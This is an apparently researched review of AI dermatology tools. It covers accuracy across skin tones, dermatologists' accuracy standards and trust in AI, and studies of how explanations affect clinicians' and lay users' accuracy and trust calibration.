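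Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Representativity*, report the two errors separately. They trained five networks on HAM10000, a widely used collection of 10,015 images, and estimate that about 5% of these show darker skin. They then tested the networks on 165 dermoscopic images from Bogotá. They measure a gap as a network's result for one group minus its result for everyone. The table shows results for the best-performing network.

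| | All (165) | Types I–III (107) | Types IV–VI (58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.6% | 84.1% | 65.5% |
| Sensitivity | 86.7% | 88.6% | 78.9% |
| Specificity | 64.2% | 71.4% | 59.0% |
| Share of flagged lesions that were malignant | 78.0% | 89.7% | 48.4% |

The network's overall accuracy of 77.6% was close to its 83.2% on HAM10000's own test images, but it was almost 19 percentage points more accurate on lighter skin than on darker skin. Part of that gap comes from the mix of lesions in each group rather than from skin tone. Judging from the percentages, 79 of the 107 lesions on lighter skin were malignant, compared with 19 of the 58 on darker skin. The network was better at flagging malignant lesions than at clearing harmless ones, so the higher share of malignant lesions raised its accuracy on lighter skin. If both groups had had the same mix, the gap would have been about 10 points.

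The last row depends even more on that mix. It measures false alarms, although Morales-Forero and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the networks tend to call cancers benign on darker skin. Sensitivity measures missed cancers, and here the network missed 4 of 19 on darker skin and 9 of 79 on lighter skin. With so few cancers, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.095), and one of the other four networks had higher sensitivity on darker skin.

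The results for the consumer apps were similarly uncertain. The apps identified the right condition in 25.0% of images of the lightest skin and 18.4% of images of the darkest, a difference of nine answers out of 136.

Some recent evidence suggests that unfamiliar conditions reduce a network's accuracy more than skin tone does. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) compared four networks on 656 images, split about evenly among light, medium and dark skin. The gap in balanced accuracy between each network's best and worst group was 0.10 to 0.18, but the worst group wasn't always the darkest. A network trained on skin cancers did worst on the lightest skin. Its balanced accuracy fell much further, from 0.62 to 0.21, when it was tested on mostly non-cancerous conditions that weren't in its training data, such as eczema and infections.

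Kunwor and colleagues acknowledge that they had only 55 to 77 test images per skin-tone group, too few to be confident about the direction of a gap. The two effects are also hard to compare because the networks sorted lesions into different categories in each test. But the finding matters for GP surgeries, where people bring in all kinds of spots and rashes. A tool tested on every skin tone could still fail there if developers had trained it only on cancers and moles.

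Doctors have trouble with darker skin too. Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, reviewed 16 studies of doctors and medical students, covering many skin diseases. Accuracy was lower on darker skin in 11 studies, higher in three and about the same in two, though they rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. An AI that is less accurate on darker skin may therefore still be better for patients with dark skin than a doctor alone. It could also widen the gap in accuracy between patients with dark and light skin. In one of the studies, AI support helped non-specialists less with darker skin than with lighter skin.

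The survey feature about skin tones doesn't show whether a tool works equally well on all of them, because it describes only the people the tool was developed and tested on. Respondents presumably took broad testing as a sign of equal performance, but that can be wrong. Networks trained on HAM10000 appear to have done worse on darker skin, even though the dataset's share of darker skin roughly matches that of the population it came from.

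Results for each skin type are hard to get. Many large image collections don't record skin tone, and the Fitzpatrick scale was designed to classify how skin reacts to sunlight, not its colour, as *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (2025) points out. Experts advising NICE would prefer to measure skin tone with an instrument. In two of the main DERM studies, 0% and 1% of participants had black skin. The company's later data on types V and VI show no missed cancers, but NICE considers the numbers too small to rely on.

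NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) therefore treats DERM's accuracy on skin types V and VI as essential evidence, without which the committee can't recommend routine use. Until that evidence exists, patients with these skin types must have a second read. Collecting it will be slow, because a service that found 1,000 skin cancers would expect fewer than five in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups. Some of those would be on the palms or soles, which DERM can't assess.

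## How accurate Australian dermatologists want AI to be

In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025) asked 122 Australian dermatologists how accurate AI should be. Of these, 52% wanted an AI that supports their diagnoses to be at least as good as the best dermatologist. The dermatologists accepted a lower standard for AI that helps non-specialists with screening.

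### Who answered and how far they trusted AI

The researchers sent the survey to all fellows and trainees of the Australasian College of Dermatologists in April 2024 and advertised it at the college's conference in May. The 105 fellows and 17 trainees who completed it had 17.5 years of experience on average.

Of the dermatologists, 56.6% had never used AI for clinical purposes such as a second opinion, and another 31.1% had used it only rarely. Only 24.6% were willing to trust AI tools for diagnosing skin cancer, while 39.4% were unwilling. The others were neutral, felt they lacked the experience to say, or didn't answer. Asked how accurate the tools were, 44.2% said poor or fair, 8.2% said good and nobody said excellent, while 41% felt unable to judge. Australia's regulator had not approved any AI tool for diagnosing melanoma at the time, so some of this reluctance was probably caution about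 an unapproved product.

The figures on use may already be out of date. For *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, Karampinis, Zoumpourli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 300 dermatologists in 13 countries, not including Australia, from January 2025 to January 2026. They found that 61% had used AI in their practice, but most of these users named chatbots, and only 36 named specialised systems such as lesion classifiers.

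### A stricter standard for advice than for screening

Partridge and colleagues asked what level of error would be acceptable from AI in two different uses.

| AI's performance should be | Decision support for dermatologists | Melanoma screening by non-specialist health workers |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the best dermatologist | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| Equal to the best | 30.3% | 23.0% |
| Better than the average | 18.0% | 23.8% |
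| Equal to the average | 18.9% | 24.6% |
| Equal to the worst | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| No answer | 6.6% | 6.6% |

The median answer was "equal to the best" for decision support and one step lower on the scale, "better than the average", for screening. Partridge and colleagues write that most participants asked only for the level of an average dermatologist for screening, but two thirds of those who answered wanted the AI to be better than that.

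Setting the lower standard for screening may seem odd, because a dermatologist can catch some of the AI's mistakes that a non-specialist may not notice. Advisers to the US regulator used similar reasoning in 2022, when they wanted higher sensitivity and specificity from stand-alone devices than from devices that support a clinician, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary General and Plastic Surgery Devices Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022). They generally agreed that devices for lay people should meet essentially the same standards as professionals' devices, and some members wanted stricter ones (FDA, 2022).

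The Australian dermatologists were probably comparing the AI with whoever would otherwise do the job. Advice worse than their own judgement is of little use to them, but a nurse could benefit from a system as good as an average dermatologist. This is a guess, because Partridge and colleagues didn't ask for reasons. The pattern isn't unique to Australian dermatologists in 2024. Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, questioned 632 eye specialists, radiologists and dermatologists in Australia and New Zealand. For screening, 64% wanted AI to be better than the average specialist, compared with 80% for decision support. German surgeons also set a higher standard for treatment decisions than for screening, according to *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence*.

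Developers can't convert these answers into a target sensitivity or specificity, because respondents had to imagine how often the best dermatologist is wrong and the question didn't separate missed cancers from false alarms.

The 122 respondents were 16.2% of those invited, so about 630 people didn't take part. People with strong views on AI, for or against, were probably more likely to answer, and we don't know which way this skewed the results. Among those who answered the question about decision support, 56% wanted AI to match or beat the best dermatologist. If 45% of the non-respondents feel the same, the figure for the whole college would be about 47%, so the survey can't show that most Australian dermatologists hold this view. The difference between the two uses is more reliable, because the same people answered both questions. Other surveys of dermatologists have also had low response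 rates. Scheetz and colleagues reached 13.2% of the same college, and an American survey reached 3.9% of those invited.

### Performance figures and explanations

Partridge and colleagues also asked dermatologists what they need to know before they can trust AI and how much various risks concern them. The table shows the reported items for each question.

| Essential or highly important to know | Share | Concerned to a large or very large extent | Share |
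|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and performance figures | 91% | Inaccurate screening or diagnosis | 59.3% |
| The AI's limitations | 90.2% | Health care passing to large technology companies | 59.3% |
| Data and populations behind it | 82% | Not understanding how the AI reached its result | 56.5% |
| Its intended purpose | 81.2% | Cybersecurity | 52.8% |
| Its benefits | 77.9% | | |

Most of the dermatologists want both performance and explanation, but the 91% and the 56.5% don't show which they care about more. The 91% is the share who want a piece of information, while the 56.5% is the share who worry about a risk, and worry also depends on how likely they think the problem is. Respondents could also rate every item highly without having to choose between them.

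Only the concerns about inaccuracy and lack of understanding come from the same question, and they are almost tied. If about 108 people answered, as the percentages suggest, 64 were strongly concerned about inaccuracy and 61 about not understanding the result. The concerns may also overlap, since a doctor who can't see how an AI reached its answer is less able to notice when it is wrong. German dermatologists, who did have to trade one feature against another, gave accuracy more weight than explainability.

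### What has changed since 2019

Scheetz and colleagues ran their survey between June and August 2019, and 97 of the respondents were members of the same Australian college. Partridge and colleagues reused some of the questions. Between the two surveys, the share of dermatologists who had ever used AI in clinical work rose from 14.4% to 43.4%.

The standard they set for AI changed much less. In 2019, 63% wanted decision support to match or beat the best dermatologist, compared with 56% of those who answered in 2024. The share who wanted it to beat the best fell from 30.9% to 23.7%, while the share who wanted it to be equal stayed at about 32%. (The order of the figures in the 2019 paper suggests that 30.9% is the radiologists' result, but the only alternative, 23.9%, is not a possible share of the 97 dermatologists.) A drop of seven points between two samples of about 100 could easily be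 due to chance.

Views on how AI should fit into the clinic are harder to compare because dermatologists were asked about different workflows. In 2019, 67% said they would consider one in which AI analyses a patient's images and a specialist then reviews both the images and the findings. In 2024, researchers described a national melanoma screening programme in which a trained technician photographs the patient's whole body and takes dermoscopic images of suspicious lesions. AI then classifies the images and generates a report, and a dermatologist reviews the report remotely, signs it off and decides what to do next. Only 25.4% endorsed this, and 30.3% were unsure.

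This doesn't mean that trust in AI collapsed. Saying you would consider something is a weak commitment, and respondents may have objected to other parts of the 2024 proposal, such as a technician choosing the lesions, a dermatologist never meeting the patient, or mass screening itself. 43% found the workflow at least moderately acceptable, and about as many found it slightly acceptable or not acceptable at all. The workflow also kept a dermatologist in every case, whereas DERM now discharges patients with harmless lesions without one in 18 NHS trusts, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*.

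### What clinicians want AI for

For *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 dermatologists, six GPs with an interest in skin cancer and seven melanographers, who photograph and screen patients' skin. Most worked in Australia or New Zealand, and 25 of the 30 had used AI tools for melanoma in clinics or in research. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts, so the interviews show how experienced users think but not how common each view is. H. Peter Soyer, who co-authored this study and both Australian surveys, holds shares in MoleMap, which makes one of the tools that interviewees had used.

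The interviewees said a good decision combines many pieces of information, such as the patient's history, their other moles and how the lesion feels. An AI that analyses only a picture contributes one piece, and some interviewees had found that even this wasn't useful. One dermatologist's software circled every small change in a patient's moles, so the dermatologist turned it off and compared the pictures by hand.

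Many clinicians preferred to make up their own mind before looking at the AI's answer. It usually agreed, which they enjoyed. One melanographer called it "a reassuring little friend in clinic". If it flagged something they had dismissed, they would look again. In the few cases where they were undecided, they used it as a second opinion, though one dermatologist compared it to a less expert colleague.

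The dermatologists were most willing to override AI when it judged a lesion less suspicious than they did. One would remove a lesion that still looked suspicious even if the AI or a colleague called it benign. This fits an earlier survey that Karampinis and colleagues cite. When AI suggested cancer in a lesion that dermatologists had thought benign, 76% said they would be more likely to take a biopsy. When it suggested that a suspicious lesion was benign, 73% said this would not make a biopsy less likely. Doctors who react this way will catch some cancers they would have missed, but they won't prevent many unnecessary biopsies, which some interviewees hoped a second opinion could do.

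Interviewees thought AI was most likely to sway people who were inexperienced or who saw its answer before forming their own. One melanographer admitted relying on it most when starting out. Another worried about losing skills if the tool disappeared, and a dermatologist called AI "the ultimate shortcut for people to not learn stuff". Interviewees in all three professions raised the dilemma that beginners have the most to gain from a good AI but are the least able to tell when it is wrong. Experienced clinicians can judge its answers better but often feel they don't need them.

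The experts may be too confident that faulty AI would not mislead them. Partridge and colleagues cite an experiment by Tschandl and colleagues in which faulty AI misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts.

The interviews also suggest what some dermatologists mean by wanting to understand how AI reaches its results. One listed the training and test data, how the developers took and processed the images, the design of the algorithm, its sensitivity and specificity, and its limitations. Almost all of this describes the system in general, so a heat map for a single mole would not provide it.

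### Is the best dermatologist a fair comparison?

In the survey, 52% of dermatologists wanted AI to be as good as the best dermatologist, which is hard to reconcile with the interviewees' wish to overrule AI when they see fit. Such an AI would be right more often than nearly everyone using it. Partridge and colleagues point out that when a clinician knows the AI is more accurate, ignoring its advice becomes hard to defend ethically. Clinicians could still justify ignoring it when they have information that the AI lacks, such as that the mole has started to bleed.

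Dermatologists have good reasons to demand high accuracy from AI. A dermatologist with 17 years of experience gains little from following a less accurate program. A program that can't recognise a rare form of melanoma will also miss it in every hospital that uses the program. Two Swedish women interviewed for *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* raised this concern about breast screening, saying that one radiologist who misses a few cancers does limited harm, but a systematic error in an AI could be catastrophic. Programs also often do worse on real patients than in tests, and a demanding standard leaves some margin for that.

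The main argument against requiring AI to match the best dermatologist is that many patients can't see the best dermatologist, so they see a GP or wait. In the meta-analysis in the first section, primary care doctors recognised only about half of melanomas, so an AI as good as an average dermatologist could catch many more. Rejecting that AI until it matches the best dermatologist would leave those patients with less accurate diagnoses. The surveyed dermatologists partly accepted this, but 38% still wanted AI to match or beat the best dermatologist when non-specialists use it for screening. The argument is weaker if the AI raises many false alarms, because those lengthen the queue for dermatologists instead of shortening it.

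"The best dermatologist" is also hard to measure. Suppose 50 dermatologists, all with a true accuracy of 80%, each judge 100 lesions. Through luck alone, the top scorer would get about 89% right. An AI with the same 80% accuracy would seem much worse than the best dermatologist, although none of the 50 is actually more accurate. The top score also tends to rise as more dermatologists take the test.

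People may also hold AI to a standard that humans don't meet. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, asked staff in a Copenhagen radiology department how often a person or an AI may be wrong when assessing X-rays for knee osteoarthritis. On average, 44 staff members accepted 11.3% errors from humans and 6.8% from AI, after the researchers excluded one person who would have accepted 80% from AI. In earlier tests, human readers had disagreed with experts in 10–14% of cases and the department's AI had been wrong in 13%, so both exceeded the limit that staff set for AI. The researchers conclude that AI doesn't necessarily need a lower error rate than humans if it keeps to reasonable standards and helps departments that are short of staff. These results may not apply to skin cancer, because missing a melanoma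 is far more serious than misjudging knee osteoarthritis.

Another option is a fixed target. International Business Times' *AI Skin Cancer Apps Fail Accuracy Test* (2026) reports a test of ten consumer apps in which researchers required each app to flag 90% of concerning lesions and clear 80% of benign ones. None did both. A fixed target is easy to check, but it doesn't account for the patient's alternatives. Experienced dermatologists, whose pooled sensitivity for melanoma is 85.7%, might also miss the 90% target.

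For a tool that only advises, it makes more sense to ask whether doctors do better with it than without it. Such a tool doesn't have to match the best dermatologist. It can help even a doctor who is just as accurate, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose a doctor and an AI each catch 80% of melanomas and clear 80% of harmless lesions, and the doctor takes a biopsy whenever either one flags a lesion. If their errors are unrelated, together they catch 96% of melanomas but clear only 64% of harmless lesions. In practice they would make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, and it may or may not justify the extra biopsies.

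The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now uses this comparison for AI that assists doctors trained in skin cancer. Its *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) requires manufacturers to show that doctors using the device are more accurate than doctors without it. The device alone must also detect at least 90% of the cancers most likely to spread, unless the manufacturer can justify a lower figure on clinical grounds. The order doesn't specify which measure of accuracy to use when comparing the doctors, which matters because a device can raise sensitivity simply by prompting more biopsies. It also doesn't cover screening or triage, where the Australian dermatologists were most willing to accept less than the best.

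## What explanations do for dermatologists and lay users

Survey respondents judged explanations that they had only read about, but researchers can also show people real explanations and measure what changes. An explanation could have four effects that are easy to confuse. It could raise a person's trust in the AI's answer, raise a doctor's confidence in their own diagnosis, make diagnoses more accurate, or improve trust calibration, which is how closely a person's trust follows how often the AI is right. Better calibration means trusting right answers more and wrong answers less, so calibration can improve even while average trust falls. If a doctor's trust rises equally for right and wrong answers, calibration hasn't improved, and the doctor may accept more of the AI's mistakes.

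Much of the research in this field has focused on building explanations. The systematic review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explainable AI for diagnosing skin cancer. Image-based explanations were the most common type, appearing in 17 of them.

### A test with 116 clinicians

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large test of explanations that use dermatologists' own criteria. The researchers knew of only one earlier large test of explanations with doctors reading dermoscopic images, and those doctors mostly ignored the explanations. Their group at the DKFZ also ran the 2024 German survey.

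The team first had 14 dermatologists annotate 3,611 dermoscopic images of melanomas and nevi. Knowing each diagnosis, the dermatologists chose the features that supported it from a list of 18 and marked where they appeared in the image. A network then learned to detect these features. It classifies a lesion as melanoma if it detects at least two of the ten features that indicate melanoma. Training also penalised the network when the regions that influenced its answer overlapped little with those the dermatologists had marked. On test images it had a balanced accuracy of 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network, so building in the explanation did not make it less accurate.

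For each lesion, the system names a feature, states whether it found "strong evidence" or only "some evidence" of it, and outlines the region that mattered most. The researchers chose outlines because the dermatologists who advised them complained that coloured heat maps hid the lesion.

The participants were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and one specialist nurse. All but seven diagnosed the same 15 images, about half of which showed melanomas, three times. Between July and October 2022 they worked without AI and had to name the features they saw and mark them on the image. In November they saw the AI's answer, and in December they saw its answer and explanation. The other seven, who had taken part in a pilot study with different images, joined in November. At least two weeks passed between phases, and the researchers didn't tell participants that the lesions were the same.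 For each lesion, participants could choose melanoma, a nevus to remove or a nevus to leave in place.

The table's figures on removal, confidence and trust come from an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2023).

| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Sensitivity | 59.6% | 63.9% | 67.9% |
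| Specificity | 72.8% | 80.8% | 78.6% |
| Melanomas they would remove | 74.5% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| Nevi they would leave in place | 57.6% | 48.8% | 46.0% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1–10) | 6.66 | 7.52 | 7.78 |
| Trust in the AI's answer (1–10) | not asked | 6.72 | 6.96 |

The AI's answer alone raised balanced accuracy by about six points. Adding the explanation raised it by another 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance (P = 0.34). With the explanation, 52 participants did better than with the answer alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same.

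The explanations did not help clinicians decide which lesions to remove, a decision that matters more to a patient than the name the doctor gives the lesion. Seeing the AI's answer made clinicians remove many more melanomas, and also more harmless moles. Adding an explanation did not lead them to remove noticeably more melanomas, but they removed about three more of every 100 harmless moles. The paper doesn't report whether that increase could be due to chance.

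Confidence and trust both rose by statistically significant amounts. Chanda and colleagues report increases of 12% for confidence and 18% for trust, but the averages in the table rose by only about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, or 3.5%. The larger figures probably come from calculating a percentage change for each image and then averaging those changes. A rating that goes from 2 to 4 rises by 100%, while one that goes from 4 to 2 falls by only 50%, so this average can be well above zero even when ratings have barely changed overall.

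### What the order of the phases leaves uncertain

Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so the effect of the explanation is mixed with the effect of seeing the lesions again. Practice could have raised accuracy in the last phase, in which case the explanation contributed even less than 0.9 points. Clinicians could also have recognised lesions and repeated their earlier answers, which would have hidden part of the explanation's effect. Most participants had already named the features themselves in the first phase, so the explanation may have given some of them nothing new.

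The same problem affects the gain from the AI's answer alone. However, six points is a lot to attribute to practice, especially as nothing in the published procedure suggests that participants learned the correct diagnoses between phases. The researchers could have controlled for order by giving half of the participants the explanations first, or by showing a comparison group the plain answer twice.

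Trust and confidence ratings are also more vulnerable than accuracy to participants' wish to meet the researchers' expectations. Participants watched a video about the explanations before the last phase, so they knew what was new and could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find. The team later acknowledged that this wish can influence such ratings and gave it as a reason for its next study, which tracked dermatologists' eye movements.

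### The eye-tracking study

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 lesions each, eight melanomas and eight nevi, first with the AI's answer and then with the answer and an explanation. The order was again the same for everyone. An earlier version, by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024), reports an average gap of three weeks between the two phases. A webcam recorded where 51 of the dermatologists looked, and the other 25 wore a dedicated eye tracker.

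The dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a gain of 2.8 points that is unlikely to be chance alone (P = 0.013). Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Because half of the lesions were melanomas, the gain means about one more correct diagnosis for every 36 lesions, or less than half of one per dermatologist. The effect size was 0.29 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. The webcam group gained 3.2 points. The group with the dedicated tracker gained 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant, but with only 25 people, this is weak evidence against a real gain.

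The two studies' results may be compatible, although only one found a significant gain in accuracy. Judging from the reported P value, the true gain in the second study could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 5 points, a range that includes the 0.9-point gain in the first. Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for a real difference. The AI in the second study was more accurate, participants only had to diagnose and not rate anything, and they saw only the explanation that the system was most certain of. Any of these, or chance, could have contributed to the difference.

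The two studies differ on whether experience affects how much clinicians gain from explanations. In the first, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy gained slightly more (correlation 0.2), and those who rarely used dermoscopy did worse with explanations. In the second, the gain had no significant correlation with experience (−0.08, P = 0.55). The first study measured experience by how regularly participants used dermoscopy and whether they took part in research on it, while the second used years of work as a dermatologist. Both results may be right, because a doctor can work for 20 years without much interest in dermoscopy.

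The eye trackers counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one point.

| Average fixations per lesion | AI's answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist agreed with the AI | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Dermatologist disagreed with the AI | 19.6 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists looked longer at lesions when they disagreed with the AI, with or without an explanation. The explanation added about three fixations averaging 0.3 seconds each, or less than a second of extra looking. When the AI was wrong, fixation counts did not differ significantly with and without explanations, so the explanations don't seem to have made doctors look harder at the AI's mistakes. More experienced dermatologists needed fewer fixations. Eye tracking can't show why someone looks at something, so a long look could mean careful checking or confusion.

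Both studies used only melanomas and nevi that a doctor had found suspicious enough to biopsy, and gave no information about the patient. Explanations may matter less in a clinic, where most lesions are clearly benign. Chanda and colleagues write that only prospective studies in real clinics can settle whether explanations help. The team that built the system also ran both studies, although it published its hypotheses and analysis plan for the first one before collecting data.

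### When the AI or its explanation is wrong

A doctor who asks for explanations may mainly want to know when not to believe the AI. In the first study, clinicians agreed with the AI's wrong answers 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them. The increase could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 11. Assuming the AI was right on 81% of the lesions, agreement with its correct answers rose from about 80% to 82%. Agreement therefore rose at least as much for wrong answers as for right ones, whereas explanations that helped clinicians judge when to trust the AI would have the opposite effect.

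The clinicians' trust also didn't follow the AI's certainty. In the last phase, they could see whether the system had strong evidence for any feature, and they rated their trust at 6.95 out of 10 when it did and 6.96 when it did not. Trust depended much more on whether the AI agreed with them. Their rating was 7.55 when it agreed and 4.80 when it disagreed, so they trusted the AI least in the cases where it could correct them.

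Clinicians trusted the AI slightly more when its features matched the ones they had picked, but only when both called the lesion a melanoma. For nevi, the AI's most common explanation was "melanoma simulator", a harmless mole that resembles melanoma. The AI learned this label from one annotator, who had chosen it for most of the nevi, and many participants disagreed with it. Matching features are also a weak test of whether the AI is right, because clinicians don't agree much on features. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), two clinicians' lists for the same lesion overlapped by 0.28 on average, and the AI's list overlapped with a clinician's by 0.27.

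Explanations can also be wrong about the AI itself, for instance when a saliency map highlights a region that had little to do with the answer. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how such errors affect people in a non-medical study. Two hundred participants looked at line charts that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A heat map highlighted the part of the line that the AI had supposedly used. Depending on the group, it overlapped with the part the AI had actually used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice charts with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

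Participants given explanations that were 70% or 55% correct predicted the AI's answers less well than those given fully correct ones. The result for 85% correct explanations was inconclusive, so small errors may not matter. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than guessing. Participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only in the group with fully correct explanations, which suggests the others couldn't tell how well they had understood the AI.

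The researchers used charts because people can't rely on prior knowledge to interpret them, the way a dermatologist can with a mole. This helps isolate the effect of explanations, but it makes the experiment a poor model of a skin clinic. Patients are probably more like the participants than dermatologists are. Baer and colleagues also describe earlier experiments on tasks where people had some prior knowledge. When people sorted photos of birds with an AI's help, incorrect explanations made them less accurate, particularly if they weren't experts. In a task on architectural styles, incorrect explanations also made people worse at the task when they later did it alone.

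### Lay users and trust calibration

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) studied lay users in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. In October 2025, 418 people in the UK each looked at an AI's results for 15 skin lesions. The researchers recruited them through an online panel, in proportions that matched the population by sex, age and region, though two thirds had a university degree. For each lesion, participants saw the picture and three pieces of information:

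- a melanoma score from 0 to 100, where a higher number means that melanoma is more likely
- a reliability score from 0 to 100, which is low when the picture is unlike those the AI learned from
- a saliency map of the pixels that most influenced the melanoma score, with the outline of the lesion as an expert had drawn it

An AI's melanoma score and saliency map can look convincing even when its reliability score is low. For one lesion, the melanoma score was 98 and the saliency map overlapped with the expert's outline by 90%, but the reliability score was 11. This means that the lesion was unlike those the AI was trained on and that users should treat the 98 with caution.

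The researchers randomly assigned participants to five different introductions.

| Introduction | What participants saw before they started |
|---|---|
| Low information | No examples |
| Positive examples | Two results of which the AI was confident |
| Negative examples | Two results of which the AI was not confident |
| Full disclosure | One of each |
| Limitations | One of each, and a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture can change the AI's result a lot |

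For each lesion, participants used sliders to rate how much they trusted the result and how trustworthy and accurate they thought it was. They also answered a 30-item questionnaire on trust in the system before and after the task. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between these ratings and the AI's actual performance. For example, if the AI was right on 60% of a participant's lesions and the participant's trust averaged 70%, the distance would be 10 points. They repeated this with six measures of performance, including accuracy and the share of melanomas that the AI caught.

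Only the introduction that disclosed limitations had a reliable effect on calibration, and only on the ratings of individual lesions. Participants who saw the limitations differed from those who saw no examples on three of the six measures for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. On the questionnaire, no difference remained after the researchers accounted for people's general tendency to trust AI. Ventura and colleagues regard these results as partial support for their prediction that disclosing limitations calibrates trust best. The effect was small, with the choice of introduction explaining about 3% of the variation in calibration.

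It is also uncertain whether the warning itself caused the effect. The low-information group saw neither the examples nor the demonstration shown to the limitations group. The full disclosure group is a better comparison because it saw the same kinds of examples and missed only the demonstration. The full disclosure and limitations groups did not differ significantly.

Which lesions participants saw mattered much more than the introduction. The researchers divided the lesions into five sets, and the choice of set explained about a third of the variation in calibration. Ventura and colleagues conclude that participants seem to have noticed how well the AI was doing. But the calibration measure already includes the AI's performance on each set. If everybody had always rated their trust at 70%, calibration would still differ between a set where the AI was right on half the lesions and one where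 it was right on three quarters. The trust ratings themselves are a better guide. The choice of set explained only 6–7% of their variation, so participants may have noticed the AI's performance, but only slightly.

Calibration did not improve with experience over the 15 lesions. Trust fell slightly during the task, but the decline was no longer significant when the analysis included the introductions. The researchers couldn't fit a reliable model of calibration over time, so this finding is based only on changes in trust. Participants also probably had little chance to learn, because the researchers did not tell them the correct diagnoses. People who use a phone app at home often lack this feedback too, since they rarely find out whether a reassuring result was right. A longer trial with feedback might have produced a different result.

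Ventura and colleagues could not show whether the saliency map or the scores improved calibration, because every participant saw all of them. Participants also didn't diagnose anything or decide whether to see a doctor. They hardly distinguished between trusting a result and thinking it accurate, since the three ratings were highly correlated (0.87 to 0.93).

### How large each effect is

The evidence differs a lot between the four effects and between the two groups.

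| Effect | Dermatologists | Lay users |
|---|---|---|
| More trust in the AI's answers | Yes, by about 0.24 points out of 10 | Not tested, as everyone saw the explanations |
| More confidence in one's own diagnosis | Yes, by about 0.26 points out of 10 | Not tested |
| More accurate diagnosis than with the AI's answer alone | 0.9 points (could be chance) in one study, 2.8 points in the other | Not tested |
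| Better-calibrated trust | No sign of it | Small effect from disclosing limitations, none from 15 lesions of experience |

The increases in trust and confidence come only from the 2024 study, since the eye-tracking study didn't ask for ratings.

Survey respondents rarely said which of these effects they wanted from an explanation. In the Australian survey, more than half of the dermatologists were strongly concerned about not understanding how an AI reached its result. If they wanted to understand it to catch its mistakes, they wanted better calibration, the effect with the weakest evidence. Patients may want an explanation for other reasons, such as knowing what to watch for in a mole, which none of these experiments measured.

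### Combining independent judgements instead of giving advice

In both dermatologist studies, the AI alone seems to have done better than the doctors it advised. In the first, it had a balanced accuracy of 81%, while the clinicians who used it reached 73.2% at best. In the second, the AI reached 86.5% on the collection the images came from, compared with 82.7% for the dermatologists. It might not do better in a clinic, because its accuracy fell to 76.9% on images from a clinic that had not contributed to its training. But on the test images, doctors often rejected the AI's correct answers.

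In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a way to use AI without showing doctors its advice. A person and the AI each judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers simulated every possible pair of clinicians using data from earlier experiments, including the answers that clinicians in the first DKFZ study gave before they saw the AI's.

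On these skin images, the method was 3.3 points more accurate than giving clinicians the AI's answer (95% interval 1.0 to 5.7), and about 3 points more accurate than giving them the answer with an explanation. A second clinician had to decide in about a third of cases. The fixed order of phases can't explain the method's advantage, because the simulation uses the clinicians' answers from the first phase, and any benefit from practice would have gone to the clinicians who received advice.

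If people and the AI make unrelated mistakes, a formula gives the accuracy of this method. With h as the accuracy of each person and a as the accuracy of the AI:

accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person agrees with whichever one that is. With h = 0.66 and a = 0.81, as in the first study, the result is 80%. The simulated accuracy was lower, at about 76%, presumably because clinicians and the AI often got the same lesions wrong.

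Berger and colleagues did the same with nine other datasets, on tasks from reading colonoscopy videos to spotting faked videos. Independent judgements did better in all nine, mainly because of the cases where a person and the AI disagreed.

| | Person who saw the AI's advice | Second person who decided independently |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 34% switched to the right answer | 71% chose the right answer |
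| AI was wrong | 80% kept the right answer | 47% chose the right answer |

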